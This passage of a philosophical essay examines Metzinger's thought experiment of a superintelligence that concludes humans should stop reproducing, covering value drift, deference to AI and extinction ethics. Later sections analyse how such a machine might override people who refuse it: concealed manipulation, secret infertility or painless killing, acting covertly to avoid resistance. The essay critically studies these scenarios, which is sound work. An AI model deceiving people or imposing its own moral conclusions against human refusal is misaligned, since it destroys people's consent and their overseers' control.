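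Readers on the website LessWrong argued about where the mistake lay. Yudkowsky imagined showing the story to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. A commenter called cousin_it continued the scene by having the human admit that he isn't smart enough to answer and ask to be made a little smarter. The AI then asks which upgrades are safe. The joke describes a real problem, because a person needs good judgment to tell which changes to his judgment are improvements.

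Some commenters thought they could find the faulty step. One said that an unclear boundary around sentience does not make all living things equally sentient. Another pointed out that "valuing everything worthwhile" just means valuing whatever is valuable, and that a more intelligent Armstrong should have spotted the circularity. On this reading, the process is at fault because the later Armstrongs reason badly. Armstrong answered one such critic by inviting him to substitute his own example of drift.

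Gloor, who replied to Metzinger four years later, disagreed with Armstrong in the comments. He compared Armstrong's refusal to that of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because the same arguments would lead to rights for women. In Gloor's view, Armstrong 1 has no say in the outcome, even one as counterintuitive as negative utilitarianism, until he has gone through all the arguments. Gloor agreed that something had gone wrong in this particular story, but he judged this by the reasoning at each step rather than by the shocking end.

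Gloor is right that horror does not refute an argument, but it can be evidence against a long one. Suppose Armstrong finds each of seven steps 90 per cent convincing. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all seven are sound is only 48 per cent. He can reasonably reject the conclusion without knowing which step is wrong. The eighteenth-century man could have reasoned the same way, but his horror depended on false beliefs about the people concerned and should have weakened once he learned the truth. Metzinger supposes that our horror at extinction would persist even if all our factual errors were corrected. He calls this bias, but the horror might equally persist because it did not depend on a mistake.

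Another commenter, Vratko_Polak, imagined children who discover that they will grow up to care more about work than play and look for a way to prevent it. Their dismay is a poor reason to stop them growing up. But a child who foresaw that he would join a cult would have a good reason to change course, even though he would be just as content as an adult. The two cases differ in how the change happens. Children grow up by gaining experience and learning to judge for themselves, which a cult tries to prevent.

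A simple safeguard would be to let an AI revise a person's values only if that person could now accept the eventual result. A commenter called nigerweiss pointed out that a committed racist would then never improve, and suggested allowing only two or three steps at first. Metzinger's machine takes no such precautions. Each of Armstrong 7's predecessors approved of the next, but most people in Metzinger's story never approve of anything the machine concludes about them.

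### Bostrom's preserve

In Armstrong's story it is unclear whether the end point is an improvement. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a case in which it would be an improvement, at least morally. People build an AI to find out what is objectively right and then do it. Suppose the answer is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. We would all die in the process, because human brains are an inefficient way to produce pleasure.

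Bostrom was reluctant to accept this and proposed a compromise. The AI could set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and other animals would flourish for billions of years, and devote the other hundred billion galaxies to pleasure. He granted that anyone who prefers this plan does not put morality first unconditionally, but he thought such a person could still give morality great weight.

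Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees, arguing that the two plans differ only inside the Milky Way, so what happens elsewhere should make no difference to the choice. Bostrom might be choosing 10²⁴ thriving beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be far worse than anything people have done on Earth. Häggström compares Bostrom's talk of fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but does not think either of them can call it moral.

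Häggström's objection succeeds against someone who really accepts hedonistic utilitarianism. Most people, however, think morality allows them to keep something for themselves, and would call a woman generous if she gave away all but a tiny fraction of her fortune. They can accept Bostrom's compromise, but only because they reject hedonistic utilitarianism, which made the compromise necessary.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligence would be able to reason about ethics and so would not kill everyone for a trivial goal such as making paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that this hope requires that moral facts exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this the "Moral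 Realism Tall Order". Even if it holds, we are safe only if the moral facts favour our survival.

Müller and Cannon accept that morality might prescribe human extinction, but say this would undermine the spirit of calling extinction a "risk". They say someone could believe that extinction is ethically best and be sad about it as a human being, but claim that nobody who warns about AI takes that position. Häggström replies that Bostrom came very close to it.

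If extinction were right, a machine that brought it about would not be making a moral mistake, but it would still be terrible for us. Similarly, if engineers have to flood a village to save a city downstream, doing so may be right, but the villagers are still at risk. Bostrom's machine is perfectly aligned with morality and does not claim to benefit us, so people could refuse by saying that they care more about themselves and their children than about hedonium. That answer would not work against Metzinger's machine, which claims to be acting for the good of those children.

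In a footnote to his 2014 post, three years before Metzinger's essay, Häggström described a machine much closer to Metzinger's. It discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total of enjoyment minus suffering is then zero, which only a world without sentient beings achieves, so the machine tries to exterminate them all. Häggström also suggested that evolution might have deluded us about our own happiness. Unlike Metzinger's machine, which appeals to people's own values and only tries to persuade them, Häggström's kills them for the sake of an objective morality.

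Bostrom's preserve would not satisfy a machine that aimed to abolish suffering. Leaving one galaxy out of a hundred billion unconverted would give up only a tiny fraction of the universe, but as far as anyone knows, all suffering is on Earth, so a preserve for humanity would keep all the human suffering there is. People could instead offer to stay on Earth for ever, which would prevent nearly all the suffering the machine expected if they would otherwise have filled thousands of galaxies. Häggström's objection would apply again, though, because keeping other galaxies empty does not help a child in pain on Earth.

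### The makers' judgment calls

Metzinger's machine has no moral facts to find, so it has to work from human values. In his reply to Metzinger, Gloor doubts that these values determine an answer, and argues that there is no uniquely correct way to teach an AI ethics. Its makers would need to know exactly what they meant by "ethics", and they may not mean anything precise or agree with each other. Gloor quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who says that expecting an AI to solve ethics is like expecting mathematics to solve it, because if garbage goes in, garbage comes out.

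The makers could try to teach by example, but they would have to pick and label the examples. They would also have to decide what the AI should infer from people's behaviour. If it assumed that people's choices reveal what they value, it could never conclude that humans are biased. It would see people having children and infer that they value having children. If it instead worked out what better-informed and less hypocritical people would want, it would have to resolve the conflicts within each person, and there are many ways to do that.

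Gabriel reports a technical version of this problem, which is that any observed behaviour fits many sets of aims equally well. Suppose a mother has a child and then spends years protecting him from pain. She may value his life and also hate to see him suffer, or she may want above all to minimise suffering and have had him because of a bias. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, so the machine needs an assumption about which of her choices were mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises the possibility that some human values are also incommensurable, meaning they cannot be measured on a common scale. If that is true of family life and freedom from suffering, the mother has no hidden ranking of the two for the machine to uncover.

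What people learn, and in what order, may also affect which values they end up with. A commenter on Armstrong's post guessed that reading a hundred heartwarming stories would make her care more about others, while reading a hundred stories of people treating each other badly would make her care less. Vinding changed from a classical to a negative utilitarian after encountering a modest number of arguments that were new to him. He concludes that even an AI with near-perfect knowledge of someone's brain would still have to guess at that person's future views.

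Gloor infers that the anti-natalist outcome is possible only if the AI's makers allowed it to reach conclusions that the vast majority of people vehemently reject. Someone could then say that the AI has produced one interpretation of what humans should value, based on its makers' choices, rather than discovered what humans do value.

Yudkowsky similarly accepted that different starting definitions in his own proposal might lead to different stable end points, and he did not much mind which one humanity reached as long as it was a nice place to live. That attitude is sensible when choosing between several good futures, but it does not help when one of the end points is human extinction.

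Armstrong suggested counting the possible end points. He thought that if people with very different values all end up in a few places, the process influences the result more than their starting values do. Cousin_it replied that they might be converging on an objective morality. Armstrong answered that a thousand end points for ten trillion starting points would refute moral realism and show that the process was flawed. Another commenter, gjm, saw no flaw, since there may be fewer satisfactory sets of values than unsatisfactory ones.

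Gloor's argument has a limit, because the makers' choices would also shape the conclusion of a machine that praised parenthood. Human moral views also depend, in a way, on other people's choices, since nobody chooses who brings them up. The important question is how much the conclusion changes when the choices do. If researchers built twenty machines with different but reasonable methods of reflection and eighteen became anti-natalists, it would be hard to blame the result on one team's judgment calls. If only two did, Gloor's suspicion would be well founded. Metzinger describes a single machine, so we cannot tell from his story which of these results to expect.

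### A veto in advance

Gloor takes Metzinger to be asking a practical question about what instructions we should give a benevolent superintelligence that offered to extrapolate our values and would do exactly what we intended. We could leave the anti-natalist outcome possible or veto it in advance. A veto would mean deciding that preferring existence to avoiding suffering could never count as a bias. Gloor doesn't choose between these options. He wants moral inquiry to leave room for discovering our blind spots, but he doesn't want it to end in "progress" that has nothing to do with anything we now care about.

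The argument for a veto is that we may have better reason to trust our judgment of the outcome than our method of building the machine. An accountant whose calculations show that a corner shop made a profit of nine billion pounds last year can reject the total before finding the error. A machine's conclusion that humanity should die out may seem to be the same kind of mistake.

The counter-argument is that people in the past would have vetoed much of what we now consider moral progress. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad that slavery had gone, but most abolitionists would still recoil from interracial marriage, and a few might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects that even a good future would contain something that horrified us. In *AI Creation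 and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) also warns that insisting on our own norms at all costs may be objectionable and unwise, and compares it to arrogance.

This is a strong objection to vetoing everything that horrifies us, but a veto on extinction alone is much narrower. The Americans of 2000 could still debate whether their ancestors had been right, and could change course if they decided their ancestors were, but extinction is irreversible. A defender of the veto can therefore say that it protects moral progress by making sure there are people left to make it. An anti-natalist will answer that protecting moral progress does not justify the births in the meantime.

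It also matters whether we veto the machine's conclusion or only its actions. Forbidding it to reach the anti-natalist conclusion would make its advice on this subject worthless, since we would know its answer before we asked. We could instead let it reach any conclusion and explain its reasons, but forbid it to act on this one without our consent. Yudkowsky discussed something like this, a "Last Judge", who would be a broad-minded person who looks at the extrapolated outcome and gives a single yes or no. He thought such a judge might be necessary, but might also wrongly reject a good future because it looked strange.

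Gabriel offers a different reason for requiring consent. He thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, not to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. By this standard, a machine could advise people to stop having children without being misaligned, but imposing universal childlessness would make it misaligned even if its reasoning were flawless, because it would force one contested view on everybody.

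### Deferring to a machine

People in Metzinger's story acknowledge the machine as a moral authority, so rejecting its most important conclusion may seem inconsistent. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues against the view that once we recognise an AI as an authority, its judgment replaces our own reasons. On the alternative, which the paper calls a total evidence account, the AI's judgment is a further reason to weigh alongside the ones we already have.

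A strong enough reason could still outweigh all the others. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that having children is wrong, and believes the machine is ten times as likely to condemn having children if it is wrong as if it is not. If the machine condemns it, she should raise her estimate to about 9 per cent. If she believed the machine was a thousand times as likely, rather than ten, she should raise it to about 91 per cent.

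She could estimate that ratio for a weather forecaster by comparing past forecasts with the weather, but ethics has no agreed list of correct answers to check against. If "wrong" means "contrary to what people would accept on reflection", as it might for an anti-realist, she could at least see whether people accept the machine's conclusion after hearing its reasons. In Metzinger's story most people never do, which should lower her confidence in the machine.

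The woman might also consult more than one adviser. *AI as IA* (2025) discusses a proposal by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu for a moral adviser better informed than any human expert. The paper raises the question of whether people would consult separate AI advisers on morality and prudence, then balance their advice. A prudential adviser might tell her that a child would make her life much better, while a moral adviser might tell her not to have one. Metzinger's machine combines the two roles, so it is easy to overlook that she may have to give up something good.

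The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further and argues that humans should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI. The AIs would first have to prove themselves aligned, coherent and good at philosophy, remain willing to change their values, and succeed at less important decisions. One argument for following their moral advice is that if someone would refuse a drink after learning more about it, such as that it is poisoned, she already has a reason not to drink it. Likewise, if we would pursue different aims after ideal reflection, we already have a reason to pursue them.

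The poison example works because almost anyone would put the glass down after seeing the evidence. Metzinger's machine has shown people its evidence, and they still want to have children. Bentham's Bulldog could say that they have not reflected well enough, but that reply would have the same problem as Metzinger's appeal to bias.

If there are no moral facts, as Metzinger believes, Bentham's Bulldog instead recommends that the AIs seek a compromise, giving each moral view influence according to how many people would hold it after ideal reflection. If a fifth of humanity would become anti-natalists, the compromise might include much greater efforts to prevent miserable lives, but it would be unlikely to end all births. So even this enthusiastic case for moral deference would not support Metzinger's machine unless most people, on reflection, would agree with the machine.

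Experiments suggest that people already give AI advice considerable weight in moral matters. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five influenced participants in an online experiment whether or not it came with an argument. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 moral dilemmas, found that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, while unexplained ones had less effect.

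Neither result shows that people would give up having children because a machine advised them to. Someone who changes her mind about an imaginary sacrifice loses nothing, and she may have had no firm opinion to begin with. The ChatGPT study suggests that users with firm moral convictions would rely on a chatbot less easily, and few convictions are firmer than a parent's belief that having her child was good.

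## Extinction by persuasion

Torres briefly describes a scenario in which a superintelligence persuades people all over the world that Benatar's asymmetry is true, and hence that birth is always a net harm and having children is wrong. Everyone stops having children, and humanity dies out over 120 years, roughly the length of the longest human life. Torres notes that the scenario shares some themes with Metzinger's, and thinks it is unlikely but not impossible. Since nobody kills anyone, it is a good case for testing what people find bad about extinction itself.

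### Nothing bad, if everyone agrees

Torres thinks equivalence theorists would presumably accept this extinction if the machine had used "genuinely good philosophical arguments" and nobody had coerced anyone. They see "extinction" as just a word for what happens when every couple makes a choice that would be harmless if only one couple made it.

The philosopher Jan Narveson defended this verdict in 1967, using a form of utilitarianism that counts only effects on people who exist or will exist. A couple who prefer to remain childless make no such person worse off by doing so. Narveson concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going.

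Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion using contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. If a principle permitting extinction harmed nobody's interests against their will, nobody could reasonably reject it.

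Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that possible people may have a claim to exist. That claim might not be decisive, because contractualists usually compare individuals' claims one at a time rather than adding them up. A trillion weak claims to exist might therefore not outweigh one woman's strong wish to remain childless.

In a second paper, *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong our forebears, many of whom gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. For example, a soldier who died in 1944 to free France helped secure a freedom that the French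 have already enjoyed for eighty years, and they would still have enjoyed it if nobody were born after tomorrow. He may have hoped for a longer future than that, but his death was hardly in vain.

Torres, who leans towards this verdict, also sympathises with a further-loss view called humanism and with several arguments for extinction.

### An immense loss, even if everyone agrees

Further-loss theorists would call the same story a colossal tragedy. Sidgwick, who condemned a universal refusal to have children, was a total utilitarian. He wanted the greatest possible sum of happiness, and every happy person who never lives makes that sum smaller.

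Derek Parfit compared peace, a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only the third destroys everything of value that humanity might still have achieved. In the persuasion case nobody dies early, but humanity still loses its future, which Parfit considered by far the greater loss.

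The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another 10 million years, with a constant population and 100-year lifetimes, there would be 500 trillion more people. Longtermists, who give the far future great weight in present decisions, sometimes add simulated people living on planet-sized computers and arrive at 10⁵⁸ people. Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that by far the worst thing about extinction would be the absence of future generations, rather than billions of painful deaths. Torres notes that Singer seems to have since moved away from longtermism.

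Such totals support survival only if future lives are good on balance. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even someone sure that survival is good may need to know *how* good before deciding what priority it deserves. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp thinks the suffering in humanity's future could be so vast that it is not obvious one should deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. If the average life were worth −1 instead of +1, Sagan's 500 trillion people would become an overwhelming reason for extinction. A longtermist who believed what Metzinger's machine claims about suffering would therefore have to agree with its advice.

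Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something involves wanting it to last, and extinction would end singing, dancing, friendship and jokes. His argument does not depend on the balance of happiness, so someone the machine had convinced that birth harms children might still be sad that nobody would ever sing again. Hans Jonas thought that humans give morality its foothold in the physical world because they are the only creatures known to take moral responsibility.

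The philosopher James Fanciullo argues against views that value humanity itself as well as the welfare of future people, because the two values inevitably conflict. For instance, if future lives were going to be miserable, someone who valued humanity for its own sake might still have a reason to create them.

Vinding (2022) tries to separate the loss of happy lives from everything else people dislike about extinction. He imagines a world whose inhabitants all strongly prefer not to have children. They are at peace with dying out, and robots care for them in old age. He supposes that pressing a button would force them to have children, and that this is the only way to create a vast, happy population. Consequentialists who think creating happy lives is enormously important should press the button, which seems wrong. But if they refuse, Vinding argues, the happiness of countless generations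 cannot be so important, since it does not justify overriding one generation's wishes.

This is a serious problem for classical utilitarians, but further-loss theorists who believe that people have rights can avoid it. A surgeon may refuse to kill one patient for organs that would save five others and still think it terrible that the five die. Similarly, someone could refuse to press Vinding's button and still regard the extinction as an immense loss.

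### A good outcome

Most pro-extinctionists would welcome the persuasion case. It is the only kind of extinction that Benatar accepts, and the machine would have achieved it with his own argument. Torres takes Benatar to believe that a world without people would be positively good. Torres also quotes the philosopher Simon Knutsson, who believes that an empty world is "the best possible world" but would not call it good.

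The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", would welcome this extinction for the sake of other species. Eduard von Hartmann might have been disappointed, because he expected that if humans died out through abstinence, another creature like us would appear.

### Arguments or manipulation?

Vilaça (2026) responded to Torres's article in the same journal with *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. He objects that Torres accuses bioethicists of neglecting the subject but does not properly review their work. Vilaça's two Google Scholar searches for ethical or theoretical work on artificial superintelligence returned 259 and 174 results. Those counts do not show that anyone has treated the subject well, but Torres made the accusation and should have supported it.

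Vilaça also finds it unclear why equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views are the main positions. Torres had set out that framework in the book *Human Extinction* (2024) and in a 2025 article for the journal *Synthese*, and only applies it here.

Vilaça also objects to a footnote in which Torres associates "digital eugenics" with a paper that Vilaça wrote with Andrea Lavazza. In that paper, he and Lavazza consider whether people facing certain extinction should create non-organic successors to preserve some of what is valuable about humanity. Vilaça replies that they advocate neither extinction nor replacement, and Torres gives no argument in the footnote that they do. Torres does not appear to have published a reply.

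Vilaça's remaining objection is that Torres relies on an imaginary superintelligence. He fears that such "charismatic" threats use up people's limited capacity for worry. This would be a good objection to a forecast, but Torres invents cases to compare moral views. Vilaça's stronger point is that Torres calls the details of Going Extinct "paramount" but discusses superintelligence in general terms. Vilaça does not discuss the persuasion case, but it leaves out how the machine persuades people, which is a very important detail.

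Torres first describes the machine as using a "superpower" of "social manipulation" to convince everyone, but later describes it as offering good philosophical arguments. Torres treats people's decisions as voluntary as long as no one coerces them, but people can be manipulated without being coerced, as when a con man tricks a widow out of her savings.

The machine might talk to Anna, who is 30 and would like a daughter, about whether to have children. It could explain Benatar's argument together with the best objections to it, and encourage her to spend a year discussing them with friends. Or it could work out that she is most suggestible when she is tired and has just quarrelled with her mother, and choose such an evening to describe how much children suffer. Everything it told her could be true in both cases, but she would have a fair chance to disagree only in the first.

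If we read Torres's definition strictly, the equivalence view does not distinguish between these cases, because the definition counts only suffering and involuntary early death. If Anna never discovers what the machine did and lives contentedly to 90, neither has happened. Yet she has lost the daughter she wanted because the machine exploited her tiredness. Finneron-Burns can explain why this is wrong, since the machine has damaged Anna's interests without her real agreement. Torres could add manipulation to the list of harms, because it is an ordinary moral concept that is not specific to extinction. The equivalence verdict would then depend on how the machine persuaded people, while the other two camps would judge the resulting world the same way however it came about.

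| View | The machine argues fairly | The machine manipulates people |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Nothing bad, if nobody suffers from it | Bad, because it wrongs billions of people |
| Further-loss | An immense loss | The same loss, and a wrong to the living |
| Pro-extinctionist | Good | A better world, which most would say the machine had no right to bring about this way |

If Benatar's asymmetry is sound, the absence of happy people is not bad, and longtermists are wrong to count it as a loss. If it is unsound, everyone has given up having children because of a mistake. A further-loss theorist can therefore call the arguments "genuinely good" only in the sense that a jury can have good reasons to convict an innocent man. The jurors may have weighed the evidence fairly and decided freely, but the result is still terrible.

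### When persuasion stops being consent

The machine's superior intelligence does not by itself make Anna's consent worthless. Patients consent to operations they could not perform or fully understand. But a patient can ask another surgeon for a second opinion and find out how earlier patients fared. To get a second opinion, Anna would need an equally capable machine built by other people, and she would have no record of how earlier species fared after taking the advice.

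She could at least ask the machine to explain its methods. If it admitted that it had waited until she was tired, and learning this changed her mind, it had not persuaded her with reasons alone. But a machine willing to manipulate her may also lie about how it did so.

A better test of Anna's consent is whether the machine could also have convinced her of the opposite. Suppose it can get 99 people in 100 to accept Benatar's asymmetry whether or not the asymmetry is sound. Anna's conviction is then no evidence that it is sound. She would have believed whatever the machine argued for, so her decision reflects the machine's aims rather than her own judgment. Agreement obtained by a vastly superior mind stops being consent roughly when bad reasons would have worked as well as good ones.

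A machine with this power might still choose not to use it. A brilliant barrister can explain a contract honestly to her grandfather, even though she could talk him into signing anything. But he has reason to trust her, because he has known her all her life. Anna would need some independent reason to think the machine was being honest, and being convinced by it would not count.

Universal agreement would itself be suspicious, because philosophers have argued about Benatar's asymmetry for decades without settling it. If everyone, including his critics, suddenly accepted it, the machine might have found a far better argument, or it might have found a way to convince people that did not depend on the argument. Telling which had happened would be harder than checking a mathematical proof, because an argument about the value of existence rests partly on intuitions, which the machine might have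 changed.

People who favour extinction face a milder version of this question. Knutsson (2022) asks what someone may do if they think extinction would be less bad than humanity's continued existence. He argues that it is plausibly permissible for them to publish a book, argue openly or advise a decision-maker. His claim about manipulation and strategically leaving out relevant information is only conditional: if other people may use these methods, then plausibly so may someone who holds this view.

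That principle is fair between human campaigners, because if one pamphlet leaves out the best objection, readers can find it in another. It does not apply to the machine, because when a single adviser speaks to everyone and is far cleverer than any opponent, people may never hear an objection it leaves out.

### The last generations

If all births stopped at once, everyone alive 70 years later would be at least 70. Someone or something would have to grow food, run hospitals and care for the dying. Vinding's robots could do this work, and a superintelligence could presumably build them, but the last people might still suffer from knowing that they were the last. People often console one another by saying "it's not the end of the world", and Torres points out that this would no longer be true. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the survivor of a pandemic is distraught partly because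 he is completely alone. Scheffler thinks that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what had given their lives value.

Adults who chose this future might bear it well, but those who were babies when the adults agreed would not have chosen it. They would bear the worst of the loneliness without having consented to it, even if the machine persuaded them later. By Finneron-Burns's own test, they could reasonably reject a principle that allowed everyone else to stop having children, unless the machine could give them good lives to the end. The equivalence verdict therefore depends on how the last children fare as well as on whether the machine argued fairly.

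Benatar suggests that creating some new people might be justified if it made the end less miserable. He calls this "phased extinction". If each couple had one child, for example, there would for centuries be younger people to help the old. But by the third generation, children would have no siblings, aunts, uncles or cousins. A slower decline would also mean many more births, all of them harmful in Benatar's view.

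### The people who are not persuaded

Torres points out in a footnote that extinction does not require everyone to stop having children. A population shrinks if its fertility stays below replacement, the level at which each generation produces another of the same size. Extinction becomes likely once the population is too small to have enough genetic diversity. Torres reports estimates of the minimum population needed that range from 150 to 40,000 people.

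At half of replacement fertility, or about one child per couple, each generation is half the size of the one before. Starting from 8 billion, the population after *n* generations is 8 billion ÷ 2ⁿ. It falls to 40,000 when 2ⁿ = 200,000, which takes about 18 generations, or 540 years if a generation lasts 30 years. It falls to 150 after about 26 generations.

This calculation assumes that everybody behaves the same way. Suppose a tenth of humanity rejects the machine's argument and has about two and a half children per couple, so that this group grows by 25 per cent a generation. If their descendants do the same, the group grows from 800 million to 8 billion in just over 10 generations (1.25ⁿ = 10). The table compares the two cases. The second assumes that the other nine-tenths have children at half the replacement rate and that the groups do not mix.

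| Generations from now | Everyone at half of replacement | A tenth refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 2 | 2 billion | 3.1 billion |
| 4 | 500 million | 2.4 billion |
| 7 | 63 million | 3.9 billion |
| 10 | 8 million | 7.5 billion |

Both populations shrink for the first four generations, so the early totals alone don't show that the second will recover. By the tenth generation, the descendants of those who refused make up about 99.9 per cent of the second population. If the other nine-tenths had no children, the total would fall to 1 billion after one generation and then recover at almost the same date.

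Natural selection therefore favours the people whom the machine fails to persuade. They might resist because of religious faith, distrust of machines, a strong love of babies or stubbornness. Any of these traits becomes more common if parents pass it on through genes or upbringing. So a machine that persuaded only some people to stop having children would strengthen the existence bias that Metzinger attributes to evolution.

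The objection depends on how reliably refusal passes from parents to children. If the persuaded have no children, every child in the next generation comes from a family that refused. With growth of 25 per cent a generation, the refusing group holds its size if 80 per cent of its children also refuse, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If the machine persuaded a quarter of the children, the group would shrink by about 6 per cent a generation and eventually die out. Children sometimes leave their parents' religions, and many groups have fewer children as they grow richer, so three centuries of steady growth are far from certain.

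But if 40,000 people are enough to keep the species going, one refusal in 200,000 could be enough to prevent extinction, provided that the refusers could find one another. If their population grew by 25 per cent each generation, it would reach 8 billion again after about 55 generations. To prevent this, the machine would have to convince more than 99.9995 per cent of people, or win over enough of the refusers' descendants later.

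Torres's version avoids the problem by supposing that the machine convinces everyone, which leaves no refusers for selection to favour. Metzinger expects most people never to accept his machine's insight. If he is right, far more than a tenth would refuse. Honest argument would then shrink the population for a few generations, but the people who remained would be harder to persuade with the same argument. A machine determined to end human births would have a growing motive to replace argument with methods that could convince anyone of anything.

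## If people refuse

Metzinger predicts that humanity would declare war on his machine, and in the German version it knows this in advance. The machine is supposed to minimise suffering and respect people's interests. It can do both as long as people might still take its advice, but once they refuse, it has to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other.

The machine would consider it harmful to wait for people to change their minds. Women give birth to roughly 130 million babies a year. If each child lives for 75 years, another year of argument adds almost 10 billion years of human life. But a war would also cause enormous suffering, so a machine that expects one has a reason to act in ways people will not notice.

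### What each method takes

Suppose Anna, the 30-year-old who would like a daughter, hears the machine's case and rejects it. The machine could keep arguing, or it could turn to methods that depend less on her agreement.

| Method | What it takes from living people | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Nothing, if the machine is honest | Hardly anyone objects to the method, though further-loss theorists would regret its success |
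| Incentives and open social engineering | Money or convenience, and with them some choice | Egalitarians, because the poor feel the pressure most |
| Concealed influence on births | The truth, real choice and often children they want | Kantians, democrats and anyone who thinks a thwarted wish matters even if the person never finds out |
| Imposed infertility | Control of their bodies and children they want, and also the truth if the machine keeps it secret | Defenders of bodily rights, along with most of those who object to concealed influence |
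| Painless killing | Their lives and everything they value in them | Nearly every moral view, except those that count only suffering |

Governments already use incentives to influence births, mostly to raise them. In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar describes a Japanese proposal to spend ¥3.1 billion on parties, boat cruises and hiking trips for single people. He also mentions an Australian treasurer who urged couples to have one child for each parent and one for the country. A machine could instead pay people to stay childless. It is hard to see why this would be wrong if Australia may pay Anna to have a daughter. But a cleaner who is behind on her rent may feel that she has no choice but to accept £20,000, which a surgeon could easily turn down.

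Concealed influence could look much the same from outside. Metzinger's machine already advises on social policy, so it might recommend small flats near the best jobs and longer professional training, and justify both as good for productivity. Its real reason would be that both lead people to have fewer children. Anna might reach 45 believing that motherhood had never worked out for her. Nobody would have touched or threatened her. If she is no sadder than she would have been as a mother, a hedonist will struggle to say what she has lost, but a Kantian can say that she had no chance to agree to a plan the machine hid from her.

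Whether the machine would count this as a loss depends on the version of Metzinger's essay. In the English version, the machine's goal covers frustrated preferences, so it has to count Anna's unfulfilled wish for a daughter even if she never learns why she didn't have one. The goal in the German version covers only unpleasant conscious states, so it gives the machine no reason not to deceive her, as long as she never feels worse for it.

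Making people infertile without their consent is usually a more serious wrong than steering their choices, but the comparison is harder when the steering is secret. If the machine announced that it had made everyone infertile, Anna could protest, grieve or look for a cure. If it secretly manipulated her instead, it would leave her body unchanged, but she would not know there was anything to resist.

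A negative utilitarian can count lost autonomy as bad in itself. *On Matti Häyry's Exit Duty Generator* (2023) quotes Häyry's view that most human beings have a fundamental need to run their own lives, and that negative utilitarians may minimise the frustration of needs rather than only suffering. Deceiving Anna is then bad even if she feels nothing. But a machine that adds up frustrated needs will compare hers with those of everyone who might descend from her. Benatar calculates that if every couple has three children, one couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. One woman's autonomy counts for very little against such a total. Häyry himself wants humanity to die out only by free and informed choice, so he cannot let that sum settle the question.

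### Why would the machine stop at births?

A machine whose only goal was to minimise suffering would have a reason to go beyond preventing births. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this problem in *Negative Utilitarianism*, a note published in *Mind* in 1958. Karl Popper had suggested that public policy should aim to minimise avoidable suffering rather than maximise happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Since everyone alive will suffer at least a little before dying naturally, using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would require the ruler to use it. Smart thought that doing so would plainly be wicked, and concluded that the theory must be wrong.

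If 8 billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, they have 320 billion person-years ahead of them. Even one bad day per year would add up to 320 billion bad days. Painlessly killing everyone today would prevent all of those days, but stopping births would not prevent any. A pure minimiser of suffering would therefore prefer the killing, because it would give no weight to the happiness in the rest of each year.

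Most of what the machine wants to prevent would still occur in lives that have not begun. Suppose humanity would otherwise last for the 10 million years that Sagan imagined, with a constant population of 8 billion, for a total of 80 quadrillion person-years. Ending births would prevent 99.9996 per cent of them, leaving only the 320 billion that people already alive would live. A machine with even a little respect for the living might be content with ending births.

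But these figures assume that births never resume once they stop. If people had just a four-in-a-million chance of recovering their fertility and carrying on as before, the expected amount of further life would rise by another 320 billion person-years. People who had refused the machine's advice would surely try to recover their fertility, and their chances would probably be much better than that. So the machine's strongest motive for killing everyone might be to stop anyone from undoing its work, rather than to spare living people their remaining pains.

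A machine that gave happiness its full weight could still prefer a painless end today to another 320 billion person-years if it believed, as Metzinger's machine does, that almost no creature achieves even a neutral balance over its life. If the average life is bad on the whole, the years people have left are probably bad on average too, unless most of their suffering is already behind them.

A defender of negative utilitarianism might answer that in practice nobody could kill everyone painlessly, and that a failed attempt would cause terrible suffering. This is a good reason for any human not to try. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because our survival would then depend on the machine being unable to kill everyone painlessly.

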